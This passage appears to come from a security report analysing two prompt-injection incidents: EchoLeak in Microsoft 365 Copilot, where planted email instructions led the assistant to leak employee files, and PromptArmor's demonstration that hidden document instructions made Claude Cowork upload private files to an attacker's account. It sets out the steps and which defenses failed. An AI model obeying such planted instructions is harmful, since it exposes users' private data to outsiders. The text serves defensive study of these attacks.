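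A useful test would report what leaked. A 10% leak rate is harmless if the prompt is already public, but if the prompt contains a shared password, even a 0.1% rate could expose every customer, because one successful attempt is enough.

### EchoLeak

An assistant often has to read private files to be useful, and their contents can leak if an outsider's text can influence the assistant and the assistant can send data out. Aim Labs, a security research team, found such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and disclosed it in June 2025 under the name EchoLeak. An attacker could send an employee an email with planted instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering an ordinary question, it could send data from the employee's files to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

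Several defenses had to fail for the data to leak. Microsoft's filter for planted instructions let the email through, and the model followed the instructions in it. The software that removes outside links from Copilot's answers then missed one. The page could contact only approved websites, but the data left through a Microsoft service that was on the list.

Copilot's access rights worked as designed, so it opened only files that the employee was allowed to open. This limited how much an attacker could steal but couldn't prevent the theft. Human approval didn't prevent it either, because the data left when the employee's software displayed the answer. Copilot would ask for approval to send an email, but it doesn't ask before displaying an answer.

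A model better at refusing dangerous requests from its user would not have helped, because the employee asked for nothing forbidden. Ignoring planted instructions would have stopped the attack, but the model would have to do so almost every time. If it followed the instructions in 1% of such emails, an attacker who reached 500 employees could expect about five successes, assuming Copilot retrieved every email. Closing the outgoing channel would have prevented this theft even if the model always obeyed, though the planted instructions could still have made Copilot give the employee a false answer.

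Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers and said it had affected no customers. The flaw, which researchers discovered, is evidence that an attack could get through the whole system, but it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in practice.

### Claude Cowork in January 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an assistant that works with files on a user's computer. Within days, the security company PromptArmor (not the filter of the same name described earlier) showed that instructions hidden in a document could make Cowork send a user's private files to an attacker.

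Cowork ran its programs in an isolated environment that blocked most outgoing traffic, but the list of permitted destinations included Anthropic's own service, which could accept files into another person's account. The model failed by following the instructions in the document, and the permission rule failed because it checked which company would receive the files but not whose account they would go to. No step required the user's approval. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same open channel in another Claude product in October 2025.

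PromptArmor first demonstrated the theft with Claude Haiku 4.5. It then got Claude Opus 4.5, which had done better than Haiku in Anthropic's browser tests, to send out files through the same channel in a different task. Switching to Opus might have made the theft less likely, but a demonstration doesn't measure the success rate, so we can't tell by how much.

Limiting uploads to the user's own account would have closed this channel for both models. A planted instruction could still have made Cowork alter or delete the files it was working on, unless other permissions prevented it or the model ignored the instruction. Cowork now always runs the probes described in the previous section, so repeating PromptArmor's test today would test a different system.
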